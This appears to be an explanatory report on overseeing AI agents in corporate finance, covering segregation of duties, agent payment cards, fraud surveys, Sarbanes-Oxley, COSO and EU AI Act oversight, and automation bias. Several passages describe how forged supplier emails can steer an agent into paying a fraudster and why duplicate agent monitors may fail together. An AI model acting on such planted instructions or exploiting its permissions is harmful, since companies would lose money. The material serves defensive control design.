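A company could give one agent permission to carry out all five steps. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments concentrates decades of financial controls in a single identity. It considers this a bigger risk than an agent making up numbers.

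Suppose a fraudster takes over the supplier's mailbox and writes that the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the supplier's record. When the real invoice arrives, the agent matches it to the order, approves it within its limit and pays it. It then reconciles the payment, and the amounts agree. The company has lost $235,200, although the agent was allowed to take each of these steps.

The agent accepted the email at the first step and carried the new account number through all the others. This can happen even when everyone inside the company is honest and the agent is working properly. Segregation of duties would have given the company a chance to stop the payment, because the person releasing it could have asked why the account had changed the week before.

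The company can restore the separation of duties by giving each job to a different identity with its own login and permissions. One agent can read invoices and draft payments but can't edit supplier records. Another can flag a change of bank details, but only a person can confirm it. The payment system then releases only payments that a named approver has authorized. Microsoft's agent has its own user identity, so the company's records show which steps the agent took and which ones people took.

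An AI agent connected to Ramp works within the permissions of the employee who connected it, and the audit log records its purchases as made by the agent on that employee's behalf. But at a small company, one controller may be able to add suppliers, approve bills and pay them, and an agent connected through that controller's account could do all three.

An approval also has to apply to one exact payment. If a manager approves $235,200 for the supplier and the system looks up the bank account only when it sends the money, anyone who edits the record in between can redirect the approved payment. The system should store the payee, account and amount with the approval, and require a new approval if any of them changes.

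Adding a second agent to check the first is cheaper than adding a person, but may achieve little. Berkon warns that several agents don't necessarily provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities. Suppose each agent misses one in ten forged changes to bank details. Together they would miss only one in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated, but still one in ten if they missed the same forgeries. Two copies of one model reading the same email would probably miss closer to one in ten.

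Setting up an agent is also a new job that the old rules didn't cover. Someone who can change an agent's limit could raise it from $1,000 to $250,000, wait for a payment and then lower the limit again, controlling the payment without approving it. Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino told The Daily Upside that employees who configure AI tools should be separate from those who approve the accounting results. Microsoft allows this separation by making configuration of its agent a separate permission, but a company can still give that permission to the person who approves the drafts.

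### Setting the limits in advance

If a person approves every payment, they can refuse any of them, but someone has to be available and paying attention each time. The alternative is to decide once how much an agent may spend and where, then let it pay. PYMNTS argues for this approach, saying that agents may need only permission to spend money, not money of their own, so treasury can keep the cash in one place.

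PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that fintech companies were introducing corporate cards that AI agents can use to buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors. Mercury and Ramp both offer virtual cards (card numbers without a physical card), but they put the controls in different places.

At Mercury, a person creates a card for an AI agent in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, the agent can then fetch the card number and enter it at checkout "without a person in the loop". The agent can't raise the limit or unfreeze the card. Mercury says companies can also use its budgets to restrict merchants by name or category, and that it declines purchases that exceed a budget.

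Mercury's rules apply segregation of duties to software connected to an account. The software can create an ordinary virtual card but can't read its number, and it can read an agent card's number but can't create an agent card. An agent that went wrong or was taken over by a criminal therefore couldn't issue itself a new card and spend with it.

Ramp's *Agent Cards* describes a system in which the agent generates a payment card at the moment of purchase. The card works at one merchant, up to the amount the agent requested, and expires after its first authorisation or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. A stolen card number is therefore rarely useful. But because the agent requests the amount, the cap doesn't ensure that the price is reasonable. That check depends on the fund behind the card, a budget with rules the company set in advance.

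| | Mercury | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the card | A person | The agent, at checkout |
| Spending cap | A daily, weekly or monthly limit | The amount requested, within the fund |
| Merchants | Restrictions by name or category through budgets | One merchant per card, with 13 categories blocked altogether |
| How long it lasts | Until a person freezes or cancels it, or it expires | One authorisation or 12 hours |
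| Approval of each purchase | None | Only if the employee's own purchases would need it |

Ramp's entry in the last row relies on Ramp's *How to set spending controls for AI agents*, which says that agents inherit the approval chain of the employee who issued the card, "so no transaction bypasses your existing controls". But if that employee can spend from a fund without approval, so can the agent. Ramp advises companies to require a person's approval for payments above a set amount and for the first payment to any new vendor.

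In Ramp's *Making a purchase*, one agent picks a fund, generates the card, checks out and records the purchase. An employee with a company card does much the same when renewing a $60 web address, and few companies would require a second signature for that. The arrangement would be reckless for the $240,000 invoice, but a company would normally pay that by bank transfer, so for now the two designs mostly cover different payments.

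Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* says its cards also don't support subscriptions or other charges that a merchant starts. Nor do they support 3D Secure, a check in which the card's bank may ask the cardholder to confirm an online purchase. The lack of 3D Secure affects online shopping in the UK, the European Economic Area, India and several other places.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* sends a company a request to approve or decline each purchase an agent attempts before the charge goes through. A shop's checkout allows little time for a manager to respond, so in practice software has to answer, though it could decline the purchase and have the agent try again once a person has agreed. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) lets agents issue cards as well as use them, within controls the customer sets.

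### Does one decision in the settings count as the final say?

A manager who gives an AI agent a card with a $5,000 monthly limit for advertising has final authority over the limit, but not over each purchase. If the agent spends $4,800 on a useless campaign, the manager learns about it afterwards and can only freeze the card and try to get the money back. Mercury says a freeze takes effect immediately and the agent can't reverse it, but it only stops later purchases.

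The more choices the settings leave open, the more control the manager gives up. If an employee tells an agent to renew one web address at a known price, and the card works only for that merchant and amount, the employee has in effect approved the purchase. A limit such as "Advertising, up to $5,000 a month" lets the agent choose the seller, the product, the price and the day. The advertising agent is acting autonomously, even though a company might describe both cases as spending within limits set by a person.

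Mercury says its rules cap a company's exposure at the limits on its agent cards. This is true for each period, but card limits renew, as a treasury agent's do. Agents with three cards limited to $1,000 a day each could spend $93,000 in a 31-day month if nobody checked. Monthly limits of $10,000 per card would cap the total at $30,000, though the agents could spend it all on the first morning. Stripe's documentation shows a company setting one limit for each purchase and another for the month.

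Permission can also last much longer than anyone intended. A connection that lets an agent make changes in Ramp expires 24 hours after its last use, but an agent that contacts Ramp every few hours can keep it open indefinitely. A manager's approval in January could still authorise purchases in December, after the prices, the suppliers and perhaps the AI model have changed. Without regular review, the manager has the final say only over how much the company can lose in each period. Ramp suggests keeping a list of agents, each with a named owner and budget, and reviewing it every quarter.

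The company is responsible for the agent's purchases either way. Mercury compares them to an employee's purchases on a corporate card. The company can dispute a charge in the usual way. Mercury treats an outsider's theft of the card number as ordinary fraud, but not purchases by the company's own agent. Once the agent fetches the card number, the number leaves Mercury's systems, and its safety depends on the agent and the AI provider.

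It is unclear how many purchases agents make this way. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) tracks when businesses use AI by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. If software worked evenly around the clock, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use. But the data covers every kind of AI use, and suppliers presumably send most invoices on weekdays, so an agent that paid invoices without approval would also do little on Sundays.

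### What UK businesses would accept from customers' agents

The payments company GoCardless asked 300 UK businesses about a related arrangement, in which a customer's AI agent starts a payment to the business (*What businesses really think about agentic payments*, 2026). Of these businesses, 40% wanted to approve every payment action themselves. Another 27% were comfortable with an agent changing payment schedules within rules the business sets, and 21% would accept standing permission for recurring payments with a cap.

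In total, 48% of respondents (27% plus 21%) would accept some kind of authority granted in advance, and 40% would not. With 300 respondents, this gap could easily be due to chance. UK businesses in this survey are therefore roughly evenly split on granting authority in advance, though GoCardless, which is building payment tools for agents, stresses their appetite for testing.

These answers are weak evidence about a company's own payments. A business that receives money from a customer's agent risks a failed payment, a dispute or a wrong refund, but a business whose own agent pays suppliers can lose the full amount of an invoice. More than 40% might therefore insist on approving every payment in that case.

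GoCardless also asked what an agent should never do without explicit permission. The most common answers were increasing an amount beyond a set threshold (33%), processing refunds (29%), changing the payee or bank details (28%) and taking payments earlier than agreed (27%). Respondents may have picked only the items that worried them most, so the 72% who didn't choose payee or bank details would not necessarily let an agent change them without permission.

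### Approvers as targets

People who can release payments are targets for fraud. In 2024 Hong Kong police said an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, had received a message supposedly from the company's CFO about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes that looked and sounded like the CFO and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200m ($25m).

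The employee could have refused the payment and rightly suspected fraud, but the money was lost because the fraudsters supplied evidence that overcame the suspicion. A second approver who asked the employee about the payment would have heard about the same convincing call. TechTarget's *8 tips to improve cybersecurity for accounting* recommends confirming large payments and changes to supplier details through an independent channel, such as by calling a number the company already has, instead of relying on a familiar voice or face.

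Most attempts at payments fraud are less elaborate. In January 2026, the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) surveyed 465 treasury professionals, with Truist as sponsor. It found that 76% of their organisations faced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025 (AFP, 2026). Of these, 33% reported manipulated payment instructions, while only 7% reported a deepfake attempt (a faked voice or video) and 3% reported fraud by an insider. Email is the usual route. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations in the AFP survey experienced business email compromise, up from 63% in 2024. In this type of fraud, criminals impersonate someone by email or take over their account.

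AFP estimates that 20% of fraud attempts succeed, although nobody can count those that went unnoticed. Of the organisations that experienced fraud, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of the money they lost and 20% recovered none.

One respondent described a fraud much like the one that would defeat an AI agent with every permission. A scammer took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and someone entered it before treasury could confirm it. The human approvers, working under ordinary controls, could see an invoice from a known vendor, but the approval screen would not normally show that the vendor's mailbox had been taken over.

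AFP's figures suggest that calling the supplier helps more than adding a signature. 94% of organisations both require senior managers to sign off on large transactions and verify transfer requests by calling a number from their own records, but 63% rated the calls very effective, compared with 52% for the sign-off. These are opinions rather than measured results, but the difference is too large to be chance. It also makes sense, because a senior manager usually sees the same forged invoice as everyone else, while the supplier knows whether it has changed banks.

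PYMNTS Intelligence's *68% of Finance Leaders Say AI Gives Fraudsters the Upper Hand*, a November 2026 study of 150 US treasury and finance executives, found that only 12% (18 people) strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. That figure excludes anyone who agreed less strongly. Bottomline, which sells payment software, partnered with PYMNTS on the study.

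The study also links automation to better protection, reporting that 65% of teams with mostly or somewhat automated verification stop at least 90% of fraud attempts before a loss. Without the same figure for teams that check by hand, readers cannot tell how much automation helps. Larger companies may also be more likely both to automate and to have specialist fraud staff, which could explain some of the link.

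FStech's *The commercial payments fraud landscape*, another survey with Bottomline, reports that half of commercial clients override fraud warnings because of pressure from executives. The respondents were 100 payments professionals, so the figure is probably their impression of their clients. Still, a warning from an AI system won't help much if the approver expects to get in trouble for heeding it.

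Since June 2026, Nacha, which sets the rules for the ACH network for payments between US bank accounts, has required every company that sends ACH payments to monitor them for fraud in proportion to the risk. US companies can therefore no longer leave fraud detection entirely to the approver or the bank.

Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details doesn't prevent fraud if the phone number comes from the fraudster. Another AFP respondent's payables team received new bank details by email and called the number in that email to confirm them. The company lost nothing, but only because its system failed to save the new details and the fraudster's account couldn't accept a later wire transfer. An AI agent that copies a contact number from the latest message into an approval request would create the same risk.

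## Who answers for AI's work on compliance and the accounts?

At a US-listed company, the chief executive and the CFO answer for the accounts even if AI prepared them, because US law makes both certify each annual and quarterly report. The law doesn't make anyone approve each entry behind those reports, so an AI agent could post thousands of entries that nobody reviews before the CFO signs. Other compliance work often involves no signature.

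In PYMNTS's October 2025 survey, CFOs seemed more willing to delegate compliance work to AI in future years (62% for adapting to new regulations, 58% for filings) than to accept its advice on cash now (52%). But "compliance" covers several tasks, and mistakes are much harder to undo in some than in others.

### Five kinds of compliance work

| Task | What AI does | What a person signs | Can the company correct a mistake before it does harm? |
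|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new rules | Summarises legal changes; may also update settings such as tax rates | Usually nothing, unless changes to settings need approval | Yes, if someone notices before the rule takes effect |
| Detecting control exceptions | Flags transactions that break the company's own rules | The decision to close each case | A false alarm, yes; a missed exception has often gone through already |
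| Screening payments against sanctions lists | Compares payees with lists of people and companies it is illegal to pay | The release of a payment the software has stopped | A wrongly blocked payment, yes; a wrongly released one, no |
| Preparing tax and regulatory filings | Gathers the figures and drafts the return | The return | Yes, until the company files it; after that it can amend the return but may owe interest and penalties |
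| Posting journal entries | Proposes or posts entries in the accounts | The entry or a batch of entries, if the company requires it | Yes, with a correcting entry, until someone outside the company relies on the figures |

AI that tracks new rules usually produces a summary, and a reader can't see what a summary leaves out. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a committee sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations, describes a marketing team that used AI to summarise competitors' product launches. One data source stopped updating, and the system kept producing summaries that omitted a major competitor's new product. Software that tracks tax law could miss a rule change in the same way if it stopped receiving updates from one state's website. The damage spreads faster if the AI also changes the tax rate in the billing system,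 because every later invoice could charge the wrong tax.

Software that detects exceptions has a similar weakness. In another of COSO's examples, a system that looked for duplicate supplier records failed to match new suppliers whose records used a local currency format. Reviewers could reject false alerts, but they had no alert to review when the system missed a duplicate.

Of the five tasks, sanctions screening leaves the least room for error. A wrongly blocked payment delays the supplier's money by a day or two, but with a wrongly cleared one, the company may have broken the law as soon as the bank pays. The US authorities can impose civil penalties even if the company didn't know. It therefore makes sense to let AI stop any payment but have a person release the ones it stops. Nobody then checks the payments the AI clears, though any illegal ones it missed would be among them.

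US law requires an officer, such as the treasurer or chief accounting officer, to sign a company's income tax return. PYMNTS's *Transparency, Not Speed, Could Decide AI’s Future in Finance* points out that no regulator will accept "the software decided" as an excuse for a mistake in a return. The officer is unlikely to redo the calculations, so the value of the signature depends on the review before it. *Is your tax department ready for the agentic AI explosion*, from Thomson Reuters, which sells tax software, says auditors want evidence of who reviewed what and when, what they changed, and why.

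### Why would CFOs delegate more here than over cash?

The most popular task in the PYMNTS survey was adapting finance functions to new rules, where a mistake can affect real transactions immediately. Mistakes in a draft return or a journal entry are easier to correct, and some of the CFOs may have had that kind of compliance work in mind.

The CFOs may also have assumed that a person would still sign each filing. That could explain the 58%, but not why slightly more of them would let AI adapt finance functions, since doing so needs no outside signature.

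The benefits CFOs expect also don't show whether they would automate compliance work. In the same survey, 43% expected a high impact from agents that adapt to regulatory change. The same share expected a high impact from budget reallocation agents, but most weren't ready to automate that task.

The most likely explanation is that PYMNTS asked about compliance in future years and about cash in the present. PYMNTS wrote of its earlier 2025 survey that CFOs were reluctant to give up authority over compliance decisions as well as treasury and payment decisions.

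Avalara's *Agents of Change*, a larger survey about current practice, points the same way. Censuswide surveyed 1,505 CFOs and senior finance leaders in the US, UK, India and Australia for it in June 2026. Only 10% let AI act autonomously in tax, compliance and regulatory work, and 11% did in accounts payable. The highest figure was 19%, for financial planning and analysis. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI* notes that in six of the seven processes fewer than 15% allowed autonomous action, and that AI's most common role was making recommendations.

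Even if all 1,505 people answered about both processes, the margin of error on each figure would be about 1.5 percentage points, so 10% and 11% are effectively the same. Accounts payable is also an imperfect stand-in for control over cash, because it includes work other than sending money. But Avalara sells tax and compliance agents, and everyone in its sample had at least evaluated agents in the past year. If finance leaders were already more willing to hand over compliance than payments, that should show up in this sample.

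In compliance work, CFOs expect AI to help soonest mainly with detecting problems. In October 2025, 42% expected agents that monitor compliance and detect control exceptions to have a high impact within 12 months. PYMNTS also reported that more than 40% trusted AI to manage audit logs, integrity alerts and variance analysis. Trusting AI with audit logs is somewhat questionable, because a company needs those logs to check the AI's work.

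### What a CFO certifies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of them listed. Section 302 directs the SEC to require the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report (US Code, GovInfo). They must certify that, based on their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's finances in all material respects. They must also certify that they are responsible for internal controls, have designed those controls so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated, within the 90 days before the report, how well the controls work (FindLaw).

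Under Section 302, a CFO certifies the financial statements "based on such officer's knowledge", so one who had no idea that an AI agent had misclassified a $2m expense could truthfully certify them. But the clause on responsibility for controls has no such qualification. It makes the CFO responsible for setting up controls that bring material errors to light. If the CFO had let the agent post entries without finding out how often it made mistakes, the certification about controls would be hard to defend.

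Section 404 also requires each annual report to include an internal control report, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*. In it, management must accept responsibility for the company's controls over financial reporting and assess whether they were effective at fiscal year-end. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to that assessment.

Neither section mentions AI or requires a person to approve individual entries. A company that can show its controls work can let an AI agent post entries automatically. The CFO therefore has a lot of freedom in how to use AI but can hardly avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

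Most private companies are outside these rules, though some follow them voluntarily. Garner Health, a private company with four accountants, uses Claude for bank reconciliations and the monthly close. Its CFO, Jake Shuster, told The Daily Upside that the company isn't about to list but is working towards public-company standards and recently switched its auditor to PwC.

### Approving a journal entry that AI prepared

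A journal entry records a transaction or adjustment in the accounts, such as $100,000 of maintenance costs for March. Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of Aptitude Software, told The Daily Upside that he would want a person to approve AI-prepared entries before he considered giving the software more autonomy. He would also want to trace each entry to the transaction and accounting rule behind it, and be able to reverse mistakes. His company sells accounting technology, but he accepts that he, not the vendor, would be responsible for a wrong number.

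Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino said that the person who approves a calculation has to understand it and have access to the information behind it, and that the company has to document the review. Auditors then need to see how the decision was made, whether the right people approved it and whether the controls worked.

Companies use COSO's general framework more than any other for controls over financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Under COSO's new guidance on generative AI, a company "relies" on AI when it uses the AI's output as part of its evidence that a control works. For example, AI might match journal entries to supporting documents. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output, but not if someone repeats the matching on all or a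 sample of the entries and documents the result.

By this definition, a person can approve every entry while the company still relies entirely on the AI. In that case, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. The company should record the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose any samples, show how it resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence for someone to test the control. Han thinks a firm needs similar evidence before it delegates authority.

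How well COSO's second option works depends heavily on the size of the sample. Suppose AI matches 1,000 entries and gets 20 of them wrong. A controller who repeats the work on 25 entries chosen at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. The controller would have to check about 140 entries to raise that chance to 95%. COSO treats "all or a sample" as one category, but a company that checks a small sample still relies on the AI for nearly all the entries.

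COSO also describes an agent that posts entries by itself when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry raises no problem under company policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of new entries is then checked. The testing matters because generative AI can be confident and wrong. Even if tests showed that 99.5% of matches above the threshold were right, an agent that posted 10,000 entries a month would get about 50 wrong.

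Some errors never reach an approver. In a case COSO calls "The Vanishing Accrual", an accounting team used AI to estimate costs from past billing and record them before the invoices arrived. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly invoices, the AI failed to record the monthly cost, so there was no entry for anyone to approve or reject. The team found the gap when it compared the month's results with its expectations, but the error delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month.

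If the supplier normally charged $100,000 a month, January's recorded costs would have been $100,000 too low. If nobody had noticed until an April invoice for the whole quarter, the first-quarter report that the CFO certified could have been wrong by $300,000. Afterwards the team added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the logic behind the automatic entries at each close. These checks are meant to catch missing entries, which people can't find by reviewing existing ones, however carefully.

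AI can also influence who approves work. In an example from COSO, software that assigned audit work to reviewers by expertise sent a control-testing project to a junior employee because of an incorrect tag. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents US public company auditors, warns of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting systems that affects how work is routed and reviewed. A CFO might be relying on such AI without having decided to.

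### The US audit regulator has yet to catch up

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors who examine these accounts and controls. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, says existing standards still largely govern the use of AI in audits. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, says the PCAOB is assessing whether AI requires new guidance or changes to those standards.

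The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has heard calls for clearer rules on AI from inside and outside the agency. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), board member Christina Ho said the agency had fallen behind and that auditors needed clear principles for validating models and documenting their work. She and two colleagues had spoken to an advisory group about the same problem a week earlier, and King & Spalding concluded from their remarks in its *Auditor Liability Bulletin* that firms should expect guidance on AI governance. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that by May 2026 dozens of comment letters were urging the PCAOB to put AI near the top of its agenda.

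Much of this debate is about auditors' own use of AI, so it doesn't help a CFO decide how to approve an agent's journal entries. PCAOB official Christine Gunia said in Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* that inspectors meet audit firms to learn where the firms, and sometimes their clients, use AI. She also said that "the human element cannot be removed", but she was talking about audits and didn't specify how much of the work a person has to check. For now, COSO's guidance gives finance departments more practical detail, although it isn't law.

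### Which finance work does Article 14 of the EU AI Act cover?

Once the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 will require companies using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

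This describes oversight more fully than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. A system that acts while someone watches could also comply, if that level of oversight suits the risk. The article does have a version of the four-eyes rule, requiring two people to separately confirm a result, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

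Most of a finance department's work isn't on the Act's high-risk list. The list includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect financial fraud) and AI that sets prices for their life or health insurance. A German manufacturer could let an agent manage its cash, pay its suppliers, screen those payments, prepare its tax returns and post its journal entries without falling under Article 14, although tax, accounting and sanctions laws would still apply.

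Some cases are borderline. If the manufacturer used AI to decide whether to give a self-employed electrician 60 days to pay, it might be assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but the same check on a limited company would not count. The list also covers AI that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour. Software that checks receipts against a travel policy probably falls outside that, but software that scores employees on how honestly they claim expenses might not. An accounting package could contain both, so a finance department would have to look at each use separately.

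### How prepared are finance departments?

Avalara concluded from its survey that finance departments are deploying AI agents faster than they can govern them. The survey gives some support for this, but its best-known figures combine different answers that need to be examined separately. *Finance Leaders are Racing to Deploy AI Agents Before Governance is Ready* (2026) lists those answers.

| Avalara's finding | Answers it combined |
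|---|---|
| 76% lack dedicated in-house expertise on how their agents work | 20% are trying to hire or develop it; 20% rely on their IT team; 20% rely on the vendor; 16% have nobody responsible |
| 30% haven't updated internal controls in the past year for AI-driven actions | 17% updated them 13 to 23 months ago; 9% "within the last two years"; 2% over two years ago; 2% are updating them now |
| 7% put governance first | 6% mostly on governance; 1% entirely on governance |
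| 23% say responsibility for a serious agent error would be unclear or sit with no one | 17% unclear; 6% no one person or team |

A company's IT team is normally in-house, so the 76% reflects a lack of expertise within the finance department. Excluding the companies that rely on IT lowers the figure to 56%. That is still high, particularly since a CFO who relies on the vendor is depending on the seller to judge its own product.

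The 30% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these companies had updated their controls for AI within the previous two years. One of the answers, "within the last two years", also overlaps with the past year. It matters more whether a company has added an agent since its last update. A company under Sarbanes-Oxley must evaluate its controls for every quarterly report, but it may reasonably conclude that they need no change.

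The 7% comes from a question about the pressure respondents felt. Seventy-one percent said it was entirely or mostly about the speed of deployment, and the remaining 22% or so were presumably somewhere in between. A CFO could feel pressure for speed and still refuse to deploy an agent without controls, so the 7% probably understates how many companies take governance seriously.

Respondents disagreed about who would be accountable for a significant agent error. Twenty-two percent named the vendor, where the contract makes it accountable, 20% the person who deploys or manages the agent, 19% the team that does, and 16% the executive who approved the investment. The published answers did not include the officer who signs the accounts, though the law already makes that officer accountable for the financial reports of a US-listed company. The law doesn't specify who inside the company should have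 caught the error, and splitting that responsibility could leave everyone assuming that someone else was checking.

Contracts don't seem to settle who is responsible either. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said their contracts made the vendor fully liable for agent errors, and 42% said liability was shared. Yet Avalara also writes that few vendors are keen to accept more accountability in their contracts, so some respondents may not have read their own closely. Even a vendor that pays for the whole loss can't take over the CFO's certification.

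Fifty-three percent were very confident that they could explain an agent's actions to an auditor or regulator, but only 28% required vendors to provide audit logs of how an agent reached its decisions. So at least a quarter were very confident without requiring those logs, though some may keep their own. Forty-six percent had an incident response plan that they hadn't finished or tested. *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance* (Arora, 2026) puts the US figure at 38%.

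Only 31% required documented human review or escalation thresholds before a vendor's agent could operate. About nine in ten didn't let AI act autonomously on tax and compliance, so many companies probably have people reviewing its work without a written requirement. One US respondent in financial services said their agent acts in milliseconds while compliance reviews take hours. Unless the company makes the agent wait for review, the reviewers can only correct what it has already done. If they keep no record of their checks, an auditor can't tell whether the reviews took place.

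## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers often miss mistakes, including some that seem obvious afterwards. In one experiment, radiologists misjudged most of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion presented as an AI's. None of the studies discussed here measured the catch rate (the share of mistakes that reviewers detect) in a corporate treasury. The most detailed evidence from finance comes from individual payments and trades that went badly wrong.

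### Three mistakes at Citigroup

Citigroup, a large US bank, made three unusually well-documented mistakes between 2020 and 2024. None involved an AI agent, but each got past people whose job was to check.

In August 2020 Citigroup's subsidiary Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8m in interest. It paid off the whole loan instead, sending $894m that wasn't due until 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

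Three people had to agree to the payment. One entered it, a second checked it, and a more senior third approved it. According to the trial judge's 2021 findings, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter a repayment of the entire loan and divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal account. Staff had to fill in three fields on the screen to divert it, but they filled in only one. The checks didn't help because all three people believed one field was enough.

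The software warned the approvers that money was about to leave the bank, but some money was supposed to leave, and the warning didn't give the amount. The screen looked correct to any approver who shared the misunderstanding, so the third approval added no new information.

Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers fought to keep about $500m. An appeals court ruled for Citigroup in September 2022. The bank settled with all ten that December, more than two years after the mistake, according to Law360's running page on the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

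The second mistake happened on 2 May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell $58m of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. That created orders worth $444bn. The table shows what happened to them at each of the bank's controls, based on the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Control | What happened | Value stopped |
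|---|---|---|
| The trader's check of the total | The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million | None |
| Hard blocks, which a trader can't override | Cancelled 58 of the 349 orders | $248bn |
| A list of 711 warnings | The trader overrode all those that allowed it | None |
| A final confirmation box showing about $196bn | The trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | Rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $7bn |
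| Automatic limits during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163bn |
| Two monitoring teams | One didn't escalate the alerts; the other sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled | None |
| The trader's look at a separate risk system | The trader saw the wrong exposure and cancelled | Everything left, after $1.4bn of sales |

The trader checked the total before sending the orders, but looked at only one field. A data feed was down, so the software had multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of the index price of $7,684.40. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

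Only 18 of the 711 warnings were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override them all without reading the rest. The warning meant to catch an oversized basket of shares displayed a message that the basket's value couldn't be found. The final box showed the total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader approved it anyway.

Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418bn of orders. No one stopped any orders until 14 minutes after they were entered, and the trader then needed several attempts to cancel. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on AI agents, warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that human control is effective. That caution also applies to the trader's "cancel all" button, which appeared below 711 warnings.

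The mistake cost Citigroup $48m. The FCA fined the broker £27.8m, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9m (*Final Notice*, 2024). The FCA mainly criticised the desk for having no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013.

In the third mistake, in April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a *Financial Times* investigation. A sanctions check had stopped the original payments, and they stayed stuck in the system after the bank cleared them. The technology team told an employee to type them into a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

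A second official approved the entry for processing the next morning. It is unclear what that official's screen showed, but an $81 trillion error should be easy to notice. A third employee spotted a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup, and the bank says other controls would have stopped any from leaving.

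In both the 2022 and 2024 cases, someone found the mistake by looking at figures other than those on the approval screen. The trader noticed a bet against European shares in the risk system, and the third employee noticed the balances. A reviewer who only rechecks the screen the first person filled in is less likely to notice a mistake.

We can't estimate how often approvers fail from three failures at one bank. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1bn or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report, but nobody outside the bank knows how many large mistakes its approvers caught. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators. Lake (2025) reports in *Fortune* that experts consider errors of this size extremely rare.

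### Why approvers accept wrong answers

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that working with AI agents wears down the abilities a person needs to oversee them. They report no experiment of their own, and much of the research they cite concerns programmers, doctors and students. It is reasonable to guess that their argument also applies to people in finance departments, but that needs testing.

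According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system didn't flag. An approver who pays a forged invoice because the agent recommended it has made an error of commission. An approval button does little to prevent errors of omission, such as releasing a payment to a sanctioned company because the screening software didn't flag it.

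The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

Payment software has a similar imbalance. A manager can accept the $240,000 invoice with one click, but to reject it, they may have to write a reason, call the supplier and explain to a colleague why the company lost a $4,800 discount. The finance leader who pushed to buy the software may also be the worst person to review its proposals.

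Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen first, is a related problem that doesn't require any special trust in software. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

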